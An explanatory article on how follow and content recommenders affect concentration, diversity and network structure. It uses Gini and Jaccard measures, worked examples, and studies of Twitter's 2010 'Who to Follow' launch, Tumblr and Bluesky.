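# How personalised recommendations change the structure of social networks

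## How suggestions made to one person affect everyone else

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders people or items to show a particular user. Social platforms use recommenders to suggest accounts to follow and order the posts in a feed. Shops and streaming services use them to suggest products, songs and films. Each suggestion goes to one user, and engineers usually judge it by that user's response. But millions of users receive suggestions from the same recommender, and their combined responses determine which accounts gain an audience, which products sell and how much people's choices overlap.

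Research on these combined effects is recent. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) covers 144 articles from fields as different as marketing and urban studies, and found that their terminology is fragmented and their findings often disagree. Some of the confusion arises because researchers use one word for several outcomes, so the basic terms need care.

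### Networks, links and followers

A social network consists of nodes and links. On a platform where people follow one another, each node is an account and each link runs from a follower to the account they follow. An account's follower count is the number of links pointing to it. A follow can go one way, as when a student follows a famous designer who has never heard of them, while friendship links run both ways. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) reports 194 million users and 28 billion friendship links on VK, a Russian social network. Links can also represent less formal connections. *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* (Baten, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) draws a link whenever a person takes inspiration from someone else's ideas, as a graphic designer might when browsing other designers' portfolios.

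Real follow networks are very unequal. Smith, Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *A Blue Start*, collected almost the whole follow network of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter, as it stood in October 2025. It had 36.4 million accounts and 2.42 billion links. On average, an account had 66.3 followers and followed 66.3 accounts. The two averages are equal because every follow adds one to both totals. About 13.6 million accounts, more than a third, had no followers, while only 2.1 million followed nobody. The most-followed account had 28 million followers, over three-quarters of the accounts in the network.

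Concentration is the degree to which a few people or items receive most of the attention, and decentralisation is a fall in concentration. Followers on Bluesky are highly concentrated, but we cannot determine from a single snapshot how much of this comes from recommenders. People also follow accounts they know from elsewhere or find in "starter packs", user-shared lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click.

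### Recommending people and recommending content

A people recommendation suggests whom to follow or connect with, while a content recommendation suggests an item such as a post, song or product. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a simulated network. Its people recommendations add links before anyone posts, and every later post travels along the new links. Its content recommendations pick some extra viewers for each post without changing the links. An accepted people recommendation therefore continues to affect who sees later posts, whereas a content recommendation has to be made again for the next post.

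On working platforms, content recommendations often lead to new links, and friend recommendations often affect the content people see. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and one of the actions its model predicts is whether the viewer will follow a post's author. A recommended post can therefore lead to a new link. When VK improved its friend recommender, users added 16% more friends from its suggestions, and total time in the content feed rose by 0.28%. Utushkin and colleagues attribute the extra time to the extra content that new friends supply. This is plausible because the friend recommender plays no part in ranking VK's feed, but the experiment did not test the explanation separately.

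How much the links matter depends on the platform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* sets out three simplified models:

- **Subscription:** a post reaches the people who follow its author.
- **Network:** followers can also pass the post on to their own followers.
- **Algorithm:** the post goes to whoever seems likely to respond to it, and follower counts are irrelevant.

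Real platforms mix all three. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) reports that posts from a member's own connections and follows make up over 70% of what members see in the LinkedIn feed. Facebook and Instagram have moved a long way towards the algorithmic model. *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns both, reports that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. The figures are not strictly comparable, because LinkedIn's counts views and includes followed accounts while Meta's count time and cover only friends, but the gap is wide. A change in who follows whom will probably alter what people see on LinkedIn more than it does on Instagram.

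### A recommender step by step

Most large recommenders follow the same sequence, whether they suggest people or content. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual stages as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The system then records the user's response and retrains on it, and the cycle repeats.

A platform holds too many posts and accounts to examine them all at every visit, so it first selects a smaller set of candidates. LinkedIn's index of candidate posts exceeds one billion entries. Restricting it to the viewer's own network leaves tens of thousands, and a fast scoring model then cuts these to a few hundred for the main ranking model. X collects recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble the viewer's past interests. For the search, one model turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, another does the same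 for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. An account or post that is not selected at this stage cannot appear, even if it would have scored well later.

**Predicting a score.** The recommender now estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. What counts as a good response depends on the objective, the quantity that engineers build the recommender to maximise. For VK's friend model the relevant response is simple: does the user add this person or not? X's model predicts the probability of fifteen different actions, including liking, replying, following the author, and blocking or reporting the author. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

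score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Welcome actions such as likes carry positive weights, and blocks and reports carry negative ones.

The weights can greatly affect how posts are ranked. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a follow has a weight of 20. Post P has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a follow, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Post Q has a 25% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a follow, so it scores 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 and ranks below P. If the engineers halve the weight of a follow to 10, P falls to 0.20 and Q to 0.26, so Q ranks higher. Q's author now gets the better chance of gaining a follower, even though no user's tastes have changed.

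The objective most social platforms choose is some form of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes, follows or time spent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, they do this because engagement provides feedback on every post. A company may care about revenue or about whether users are still happy in a year's time, but it has no good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post at one moment.

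The recommender ranks the candidates by score and keeps the top few. Engineers often adjust this order. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the feed, and other platforms add rules for diversity, fairness or advertising revenue. Screen space and viewing time are limited, so if one account moves up, another moves down or disappears.

X's author rule makes each viewer's feed more varied, but it doesn't stop the same author from appearing once in everybody's feed. The weighted sum includes only what one viewer is likely to do, so it doesn't account for how many other people are about to see the same post.

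The platform logs each suggestion and the user's response. VK's log records the user, the suggested person, the time and the outcome, counting a friend addition as a success and an ignored or hidden suggestion as a failure. Engineers periodically retrain the model on this log. Because the log has no outcomes for people the recommender never suggested, the model learns most directly about the people it already suggests.

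One person's decision can also affect strangers when the model is retrained. VK's model describes each user partly through a sample of that user's friends and of those friends' friends. Utushkin and colleagues point out that a single new link can therefore change the descriptions of many users. Those users' suggestions may also change at the next update, although they have done nothing themselves.

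Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe a feedback loop in which users' choices train the recommender, and the recommender influences the later choices it is trained on. The strength of the loop depends partly on the adoption rate, which is the share of users' choices that come from the recommender's suggestions. If nobody follows the suggestions, the new data record only what people would have chosen anyway. When the adoption rate is high, the recommender learns largely from behaviour it helped to produce.

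### Concentration, homogenisation and group performance

Discussions of recommenders often confuse three separate questions: whether attention is concentrated on a few people or items, whether people's choices are alike, and whether the group does well.

The concentration of plays on a few songs does not determine how similar listeners' histories are. In a simple example, ten listeners share a catalogue of ten songs, and each listener plays ten tracks. If every listener plays each song once, all their histories are identical. If each listener instead picks a different song and plays it ten times, no two listeners have a song in common. Each song receives ten plays in both cases, so concentration is as low as it can be.

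Homogenisation is an increase in the similarity of what different people see, choose or produce. The example shows that it can be complete even when all the songs are equally popular. Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are. In the example, it is high when each listener plays all ten songs and low when each repeats a single song. Collective diversity is how evenly the whole population's choices are spread over the available items, and it is the same in both cases.

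A recommender can push these quantities in different directions. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, measure them separately for exactly this reason, and in their simulated shop individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls. Pappalardo and colleagues add a similar warning about wording: a loss of diversity does not by itself imply a rise in concentration. A claim that recommenders "reduce diversity" is therefore hard to assess until its author says whose diversity, and of what. (The formulas come in the next section.)

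A group's performance has to be measured separately from that of its individual members. If several friends all hear the same song, the overlap does them no harm and may give them something to talk about. But Pedreschi and colleagues note that navigation services can cause chaos when too many drivers end up on the same roads, even though the directions make sense for each driver. Whether such concentration does harm depends on what the group is trying to achieve, such as short journeys, good decisions or a large stock of different ideas.

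### Two designers and two sources

Suppose two designers are looking for inspiration, and each can follow one source. Source A inspires five ideas in anyone who follows it. Source B inspires four, all different from A's. A recommender advises the designers one after the other, each time optimising for the outcome of the designer it is advising.

Suppose first that the outcome is the number of ideas a designer produces. A designer sent to A produces five ideas and one sent to B produces four, so the recommender sends both designers to A. Both produce the same five ideas, so the pair has only five distinct ideas and high redundancy, meaning that more than one person produces the same idea.

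If the second designer's outcome counts only ideas that nobody has produced yet, A is worth nothing, because the first designer has already followed A and used up its five ideas. B is worth four, so the recommender suggests B, and the pair has nine distinct ideas.

| What counts for the second designer | Value of A | Value of B | Suggestion | Followers of A and B | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
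| All ideas | 5 | 4 | A | 2 and 0 | 5 |
| Only new ideas | 0 | 4 | B | 1 and 1 | 9 |

Both rules serve an individual, and neither includes a target for follower counts or the size of the shared pool. They differ only in what they count as that individual's success. Scoring new ideas rewards a designer's marginal contribution, which is what the designer adds to the group's total beyond what others have already supplied. Baten and colleagues trained SocialMuse, a recommender that suggests whose ideas to view, on a score of this type.

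The change reduces the second designer's output from five ideas to four. A designer who wants more ideas would prefer source A, and one who wants work that stands out from what already exists would prefer B. A platform that wants to help its users has to decide which of these goals to support.

Neither rule always pushes attention in the same direction. If the second designer got only three ideas from A, counting all ideas would send that designer to B, and attention would spread out only because the two designers respond differently. If A gave the second designer five ideas that the first didn't have, counting new ideas would send both to A, and the pair would have ten. And if B's four ideas repeated four of A's, splitting the designers between A and B would leave the pair with the same five ideas as before.

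A recommender that serves people one at a time can therefore concentrate attention or spread it out, depending on its objective, how people respond to the same source and how much the sources overlap. On a real platform, the result also depends on feedback, because current followers affect later suggestions. When does each result occur, and when is either good for the group?

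## Measuring concentration of attention and similarity of choices

Answering those questions requires measuring concentration, diversity and overlap. Researchers must choose what to count for each measure, and those who choose differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

### The Gini coefficient

The most common measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe unequal incomes. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. To calculate it, sort the n values in ascending order, call the value in position i xᵢ, and compute

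G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ)

Suppose six sources of ideas have 36 follows between them. With n = 6, the multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. If every source has six follows, the terms cancel and G is 0. If the sources have 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 12 follows, the numerator is −10 − 12 − 4 + 6 + 24 + 60 = 64 and the denominator is 6 × 36 = 216, so G is about 0.30.

If one source had all 36 follows, G would be only 0.83, because the maximum for n members is (n − 1)/n. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) shows that limited space in a recommender's lists can narrow the range further. On a platform with 100 posts, if ten viewers see one post each, at least 90 posts go unseen and G cannot fall below 0.90. If 100 viewers each see a list of ten posts, the most unequal outcome is that everyone sees the same ten, and G cannot rise above 0.90.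 Rampisela corrects for this by rescaling G between the lowest and highest values that the lists allow.

On large platforms, G is often so close to 1 that differences are hard to see. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) covers over 100 million authors who posted on Twitter in August 2021. G was above 0.95 for every type of response counted, from views to reposts. Lazovich and colleagues preferred to report the share going to the top 1% of authors, which non-experts can understand immediately and which was above 70% in every case. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces each value x with log(x + 1) before calculating G, which shrinks the largest values. For the six sources, this gives 0.14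 instead of 0.30, so a log Gini is not comparable with an ordinary one.

### Diversity, coverage and overlap

The same formula can measure both kinds of diversity. Individual diversity is measured by G calculated over each person's plays of each track, then averaged over all listeners. Collective diversity is measured by G calculated over everyone's total plays of each track. In both cases a lower G means more diversity.

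Coverage is the share of available items that the recommender shows at least once. With data on plays, the equivalent is the share of tracks that somebody plays. A simple measure of overlap between two users is the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of items both users chose / number of items either user chose

The similarity score for two users is 0 when they have no choices in common and 1 when they chose exactly the same items. Its average over all pairs of users is a measure of homogenisation.

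Suppose three listeners each have a different favourite track and play only that track, four times. The catalogue has a fourth track, which nobody plays. A recommender then suggests the fourth track to all three listeners, and each plays it three times and their own favourite once.

With four tracks, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Each listener's sorted plays change from 0, 0, 0, 4 to 0, 0, 1, 3, so the individual Gini falls from 12/16 to 10/16. The sorted totals change from 0, 4, 4, 4 to 1, 1, 1, 9, so the collective Gini rises from 12/48 to 24/48.

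| Measure | Own track only | With the shared hit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Collective Gini | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Coverage | 75% | 100% |
| Overlap between two listeners | 0 | 0.33 |

Each listener's habits have become more varied, while the group's plays have become more concentrated.

Coverage rises in the example even though three-quarters of all plays now go to one track, because coverage doesn't depend on how often anyone plays an item. The Jaccard index has the same weakness. It is only a third for any two listeners, even though both now give three-quarters of their plays to the same track.

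The result for individual diversity also depends on whether the calculation includes tracks that a listener never plays. The table includes all four tracks. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) includes only the items a person has consumed. Then a listener who plays a single track has a Gini of 0, since there is no other track to compare it with, and a listener who plays one track once and another three times has a Gini of 0.25. The individual Gini therefore rises instead of falling, and the same change in listening looks like a loss of diversity.

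Including every track makes more sense for measuring how widely someone listens, but in a catalogue of a million tracks, every listener's Gini coefficient would be close to 1. A practical compromise is to follow Barlacchi and colleagues' rule and also report how many different tracks each person plays.

### Whom and what to count

Sources with no followers also have a large effect on measured concentration. If 54 of them join the six sources in the earlier example, G rises from 0.30 to 0.93, although nobody has changed whom they follow. On Bluesky, where more than a third of accounts have no followers, G would be at least 0.37 even if all the other accounts had the same number of followers.

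This probably explains much of the gap between two figures for Twitter, now X. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports an average Gini above 0.45 for exposure to accounts that users did not follow, far below Lazovich and colleagues' 0.95. The audit measured exposure within the feeds of particular accounts, whereas Lazovich and colleagues included authors across the platform who received no response. The difference between the figures does not show that attention on the platform became more equal.

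Which of two feeds distributes views more equally can depend on whether the Gini coefficient is calculated for posts or for creators. Suppose Ana has written three posts and Ben has written one, and the four posts receive 60 views. If one feed gives each post 15 views, the Gini is 0 for posts but 0.25 for creators, because Ana has 45 views and Ben has 15. If another feed gives Ben's post 30 views and each of Ana's 10, the Gini is 0.25 for posts and 0 for creators.

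In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) found that a ranker combining several signals in a simulated network lowered the Gini coefficient for posts by 0.12 but raised it for creators by 0.09. Measuring concentration across creators is better for questions about income or influence, while measuring it across posts is better for questions about which content people see.

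Follower counts build up over years, while views can change within a day. Suppose a recommender brings each of the six sources one new follow. The new follows are spread equally, so their Gini is 0, but the Gini for total followers, now 3, 5, 5, 7, 9 and 13, falls only from 0.30 to 0.25. In a network with billions of existing links, even a large change to the recommender would at first hardly affect the Gini for total followers. Recent views or new follows show its current effect much sooner.

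Other measures of attention also show different levels of concentration. *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) reports that the top 1% of users in a Twitter sample had about 50% of retweets, 60% of followers and 66% of mentions.

### Time and baselines

Comparing groups at the end of a study can give the opposite result from tracking one group over time. In an invented example, the individual Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over two years without a recommender, and from 0.30 to 0.50 with one. People with the recommender end with more varied habits than people without it, but less varied habits than they started with.

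Barlacchi and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, most clearly for music, and call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory. But diversity also fell in runs where nobody took any suggestions, so the recommender cannot be responsible for the whole decline. The gain, which comes from comparing runs at the same date, is a better estimate of what the recommender changed. The decline over time describes where people's habits are heading.

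Any claim that a recommender increases concentration also needs a baseline. Perfect equality is rarely a good one, because some posts are more appealing than others and some people post more. The experiment in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* used a random ordering of stories as its baseline, so inequality in votes reflected only the stories' appeal. Showing everyone the stories in the same fixed order produced far more inequality, because it directed attention to the same few stories.

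Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared the tweets people saw with the tweets published by the accounts they followed. They collected the feeds of 463 volunteers through a browser extension. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 for the number of tweets each followed account published and 0.83 for the number that appeared on volunteers' screens. The recommender therefore added only 0.11 relative to the published tweets, whereas a comparison with perfect equality (a Gini of 0) would make it seem responsible for all of the 0.83. Some of that increase would probably occur even with random selection, because a feed with room for only some tweets leaves out some accounts by chance.

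The apparent effect of ranking can also depend on which chronological feed is used as the baseline. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, a feed that favoured popular posts from followed accounts had a post coverage of 74.5%. Coverage was 93.2% for a feed that favoured the newest posts from followed accounts, but only 38.4% for one with the newest posts from the whole platform. Ranking by popularity therefore seems to reduce coverage compared with the first baseline and almost double it compared with the second. The first comparison is more informative about ranking because both feeds favour followed accounts equally and differ only in how they order posts.

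### What the Gini hides

Distributions with very different shapes can have the same Gini. Six sources with 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 15 follows have a Gini of 64/216, as in the original example, and so do six sources with 0, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 10. The leader has 42% of all follows in the first group and 28% in the second, where one source has no followers. Reporting the top share and the number of sources with no followers would show the difference.

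The Gini also doesn't depend on who is at the top. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six people in two groups, one of which is better off on average. When a person in one group swaps shares with a person in the other, the group averages become equal, but the Gini stays at 0.25.

On days in 2021 when likes and retweets on Twitter were more concentrated, the average gaps between genders, races and age groups also tended to be larger, with rank correlations of up to 0.61. The Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, can therefore serve as a rough warning sign of such gaps when a platform has no demographic data, but it can't replace a direct comparison of groups.

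In Bouchaud and colleagues' audit, the recommender increased the Gini coefficient, yet tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers made up almost twice as large a share of the feeds as of the tweets published. Both results can be true because this Gini depends on how many of each account's tweets appeared on screen, not on how many followers the account had.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't show whether the sources at the top change. If the sources with 2 and 12 follows swapped places every month, G would stay at 0.30. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) measures this movement with rank turnover, the number of different members that have ever appeared in a top list divided by the length of the list. It also uses rank flux, the probability that a member enters or leaves the list at a given observation.

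For example, *User Participation in Social Media* (2007) reports that only three of the top ten users of the news-sharing site Digg in July 2006 were still in the top ten in May 2007. The two lists contain 17 different people, so the rank turnover is 1.7. Identical lists would have a turnover of 1.

Turnover also depends on the length of time each ranking covers. *Moving with the Times* (2020) ranks users of Gab, a lightly moderated social network, by how many different people interacted with them. More than 800 users entered the top 20 in the daily rankings, nearly half of them only once. The leaders were mostly stable in the yearly rankings, because a single good day counts for little in a year's total. Iñiguez and colleagues found that longer gaps between rankings also increase the measured turnover, since more members have time to move.

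Pecile and colleagues, using separate data from Gab, found no trend in the concentration of likes between June and November 2020. Concentration can therefore stay steady while hundreds of people pass briefly through a platform's top ranks.

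## Predicting which accounts friend suggestions will favour

People often expect that suggesting whom to follow will make popular accounts more popular. Researchers can test this with the measures of concentration, and they had a good opportunity in the summer of 2010, when Twitter introduced such suggestions to all its users within about a week. How much an account gains depends on how often the recommender suggests it, how often users accept the suggestion, and how fast the account was already growing.

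### The two-step random walk

A friend-of-friend recommender starts from the accounts a user follows and suggests accounts that those accounts follow. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, describe the basic algorithm as a two-step random walk. The walk moves from the user to a random account the user follows, then to a random account that this account follows. The recommender suggests the final account.

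Suppose Dina follows four people, and each of them follows two accounts. All four follow Petra, three also follow Quentin, and the fourth follows Rosa. The walk reaches each of the four people with probability 1/4 and then takes each of that person's two links with probability 1/2, so each of the eight paths has probability 1/8. Four paths lead to Petra, three to Quentin and one to Rosa.

Researchers also use the name "friend-of-friend" for two other rules. One gives every candidate the same chance, and the other always suggests the candidate with the most paths.

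| Rule | Petra | Quentin | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every candidate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two-step random walk | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Always the candidate with the most paths | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three rules have the same candidates, but their suggestions range from perfectly even to completely concentrated. Predicting which accounts friend-of-friend suggestions will favour therefore requires specifying the rule.

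Twitter's own system was more elaborate than the two-step walk. Gupta, Goel and colleagues (2013) report in *WTF* that three engineers began work in spring 2010 and launched the service that summer, keeping the whole network in the memory of a single server to save time. The system used random walks to find the accounts closest to each user, then ranked the accounts that those accounts followed. The two-step walk simplifies this process but keeps the main idea, and it is easier to analyse.

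### Why suggestions rise in proportion to followers

Su and colleagues proved that, in a random network, the two-step walk suggests each account roughly in proportion to its followers. If the network has E links and account j has dⱼ followers, the probability that user i receives j as a suggestion is

P(i receives j) = (dⱼ / E) × (1 − εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the ratio of i's followers to the accounts i follows, divided by E − 1. This correction is tiny on a large platform. It is about one in 2.4 billion for a user whose follower and following counts are equal, on a network with Bluesky's 2.42 billion links.

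In a network with 1,000 links, an account with 50 followers therefore appears in about 5% of all suggestions, and an account with five followers appears in about 0.5%. If the recommender makes 2,000 suggestions, the larger account appears in about 100 and the smaller one in about 10, which is about two suggestions per follower for both.

The proof assumes a network in which every account has the same number of followers and follows the same number of accounts as before, but who follows whom is random. One way to picture this is to cut every link in half. Each account then has one outgoing half for every account it follows and one incoming half for every follower. Joining outgoing halves to incoming halves at random creates the network.

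An account with 50 followers has 50 of the 1,000 incoming halves. Wherever the first step of the walk ends, the second step follows an outgoing half that is randomly joined to an incoming half. The probability that this incoming half belongs to the account with 50 followers is about 50 in 1,000. The full proof adds up the probabilities for every possible middle account, with a small correction for walks that end where they began.

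The random-network assumption removes communities, which are much of what makes friend suggestions personal. In a real network, two accounts with the same number of followers can receive very different numbers of suggestions. If every user receives one suggestion, the expected number for account j is

Σₖ (1/fₖ) × Σᵢ (1/fᵢ)

where k runs over the followers of j, i runs over the followers of k, and f is the number of accounts that each of them follows. Suppose an account's only follower is Kim, who follows 10 accounts and has 200 followers, each of whom follows 50 accounts. On average, 200 × 1/50 = 4 walks reach Kim, and a tenth of them continue to the account, which gives 0.4 expected suggestions. If Kim had no followers, the account would never appear.

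The most useful followers are therefore people who have many followers themselves and follow few accounts. Someone with no followers gets nothing from this algorithm, so it would exclude more than a third of accounts on Bluesky.

Averaged over many accounts, the proportional rule holds fairly well. In Twitter's records for 6–12 October 2015, the number of suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between groups of accounts, from those with fewer than ten followers to those with more than ten million. The most popular accounts received fewer suggestions per follower than smaller ones. Su and colleagues think this is because Twitter had adjusted its system to suggest popular accounts less often. Popular accounts had still gained the most when the recommender launched.

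### The launch of "Who to Follow"

Twitter began rolling out "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010. A panel beside the user's timeline showed three suggested accounts at a time, each with a follow button. Su and colleagues compared the links users created in the four weeks before the launch with those created in the four weeks after the week-long rollout. For some measures, they used two weeks on either side.

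| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New links per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Share of new links to accounts with at most 10,000 followers | 75% | 71% |
| Share of new links that the other account reciprocated | 38% | 36% |
| Share of new links that closed a triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles that a new link closed | 5 | 7 |

The number of new links rose by 22%. The recommender was very probably the cause, because the increase was sudden, Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained after Su and colleagues adjusted for user growth and the day of the week.

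A link closes a triangle when the two accounts already have a contact in common. Nearly all friend-of-friend suggestions do this by design, so the share of such links was bound to rise. Reciprocated links became slightly less common, probably because more of the new links went to popular people, who rarely know their followers or follow them back.

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by about 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with more than 100,000.

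The totals in the table show the same pattern. New links to accounts with at most 10,000 followers rose by about a sixth after the launch, from about 5.8 million a day to 6.7 million. New links to larger accounts rose by more than two-fifths, from about 1.9 million a day to 2.8 million. Smaller accounts received almost a million more new links a day than before, even though their share fell. These figures are approximate because the shares and the totals cover slightly different periods.

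### Why the largest accounts gained most

Su and colleagues attribute the result to three causes: the recommender suggested accounts in proportion to their followers, the largest accounts had been growing slowly for their size, and users accepted suggestions of popular people more often.

Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day, and accounts with over a million grew by about 0.1%. One likely reason is that the audiences of a celebrity's followers overlap, so each additional follower exposed a celebrity to far fewer new people. An account with 1,000 followers typically had a million different people following those followers, or 1,000 per follower, while an account with a million followers had ten million, or ten per follower.

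Now suppose that suggestions bring every account new followers equal to 0.05% of its current number each day. (Su and colleagues use this figure as an illustration, not as an estimate.) A growth rate of 0.3% becomes 0.35%, an increase of a sixth. A growth rate of 0.1% becomes 0.15%, an increase of half. In general,

relative increase = growth from suggestions / growth without them

so the same addition makes the most difference to accounts that were growing slowly.

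To see how this affects concentration, suppose a group of small accounts and a group of large accounts each have a million followers in total.

| | Small accounts | Large accounts | Large accounts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New followers per day without suggestions | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| New followers from suggestions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| New followers per day with suggestions | 3,500 | 1,500 | 30% |

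Both groups receive the same 500 new followers. The large accounts' share of new follows rises because suggestions favour small accounts less than ordinary growth does.

However, the concentration of all followers hardly changes. After one day, the large accounts have 49.95% of the total with or without the recommender, because adding the same percentage to every account does not change their relative sizes. In the example, small accounts still grow faster in percentage terms with the recommender.

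When users accept suggestions of popular accounts more often, large accounts gain more new followers in proportion to their size. In the October 2015 records, users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. They may have recognised the names, or these suggestions may have been better because a recommender has more data on popular people.

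These acceptance rates and the numbers of suggestions per follower come from 2015, because the records from the launch no longer existed, while the changes in links and growth rates come from 2010. Su and colleagues expect the general patterns to have been similar in both years, which is reasonable, but the five-year gap makes it impossible to work out how much each cause contributed. If the example also makes suggestions of large accounts three times as likely to be accepted, those accounts gain 1,500 followers from suggestions instead of 500, and their growth rises by 150%. The rise on Twitter was only 50%, so the illustrative figures cannot simply be combined.

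The launch study also has no control group, unlike later randomised tests on Twitter and LinkedIn. It covers only a few weeks, and users might have created some of the additional links later anyway. Su and colleagues also caution that, without a recommender, people might rely on published lists of accounts to follow, which could concentrate attention even more.

### Evidence from other platforms

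Bluesky's starter packs, which involve no algorithm, are lists of this type. According to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), they accounted for up to 43% of daily follows at their peak. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025), which covers about 335,000 packs, reports that the benefits went mostly to the accounts on the lists and might reinforce a rich-get-richer effect. Removing an algorithm therefore does not guarantee that follows will be spread more evenly.

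Popularity can also become very concentrated when people find accounts through their content. *Meritocracy versus Matthew-effect* (2025) compares platforms where people mainly connect through existing contacts, such as an early Facebook network at Indiana University, with platforms where they follow people for their content, such as the Chinese video site Bilibili. Follower counts were more unequal on the content platforms. The platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of recommendations, but it shows that high inequality can arise without friend-of-friend suggestions.

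An earlier experiment at IBM is consistent with the Twitter result. Daly, Geyer and Millen divided the users of the company's internal social network into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from a different algorithm. Su and colleagues report that the friend-of-friend algorithm disproportionately benefited users who were already popular.

Some possible counter-evidence comes from the blogging platform Tumblr. In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) studied almost 7 billion links between 130 million Tumblr blogs, along with more than 500 million links on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They could identify recommended links only on Tumblr, and only from January 2015. They counted a link as recommended if the user created it shortly after seeing the suggestion.

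Recommended links went to much more popular blogs. The median follower count of the blog at the end of a recommended link was about ten times that for a link the user had created spontaneously. (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, whose simulations come below, describe the study as finding less bias towards popular users, but its data show the opposite.)

Aiello and Barbieri also found that recommendations made the choices of similar users more varied. They studied about 25,000 groups of Tumblr users who had joined within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first few blogs in the same order. They then compared how varied the next choice of blog was among users who had accepted a recommendation and among those who had found a blog themselves. They measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same blog and 1 when everyone chooses a different one.

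Recommendations led to more popular blogs and also to more varied choices. Both are possible because choices can become more varied within small groups while becoming more concentrated in the whole population. Suppose there are five pairs of similar users. Without recommendations, both members of each pair follow the same small blog, and each pair follows a different one. The ten follows are spread over five blogs, but there is no variety within any pair. With recommendations, one member of each pair follows celebrity X and the other follows celebrity Y. Every pair now has as much variety as possible, but all ten follows go to two blogs.

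Tumblr reshuffled its list of suggestions at random whenever the page refreshed, and Aiello and Barbieri think this may explain some of the variety. Matching users on their early follows cannot rule out that people who accept suggestions have different tastes from people who don't. The study is good evidence that recommendations need not make similar users more alike, but it does not show that recommendations spread followers over more accounts.

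### How the effect changes over time

The evidence on long-term effects comes mainly from simulations, because nobody can rerun Twitter's history without recommendations. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a friendship network that began with 100 members and gained new ones at every step. Newcomers befriended some strangers and then some friends of their new friends. For a limited period, every member also received suggestions and accepted half of them. The baseline was the same simulation without suggestions.

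While the friend-of-friend suggestions continued, the Gini coefficient for the number of friends was lower than in the baseline. After they stopped, it rose sharply and ended up higher than it would have been without any suggestions.

The initial fall may not conflict with the Twitter result, because the simulation used the equal-chance rule, under which a candidate with one path is as likely to be suggested as one with a hundred. Friendships in the simulation were also mutual, so accepting a suggestion increased the user's own number of friends, whereas on Twitter it does not increase the user's follower count. Since everyone in the simulation received suggestions at the same rate, people with few friends gained proportionally more.

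The later rise occurs because members who were present during the recommendation period had collected many more friends than those who joined afterwards. In a simplified example, ten members have ten friends each, so the Gini is 0. Suggestions stop, and ten newcomers join and make four friends each. The Gini rises to 0.21 even though the older members' totals have not changed. In versions of the simulation where users dropped an old friend whenever they accepted a new one, the delayed rise was smaller because older members had not built up the same advantage.

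A surge of newcomers can similarly raise measured inequality on a real platform. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that the Gini coefficient for followers grew strongly when many people joined after the US election. New accounts usually start with few followers, so the higher coefficient alone does not indicate that Bluesky's recommendations favoured popular accounts.

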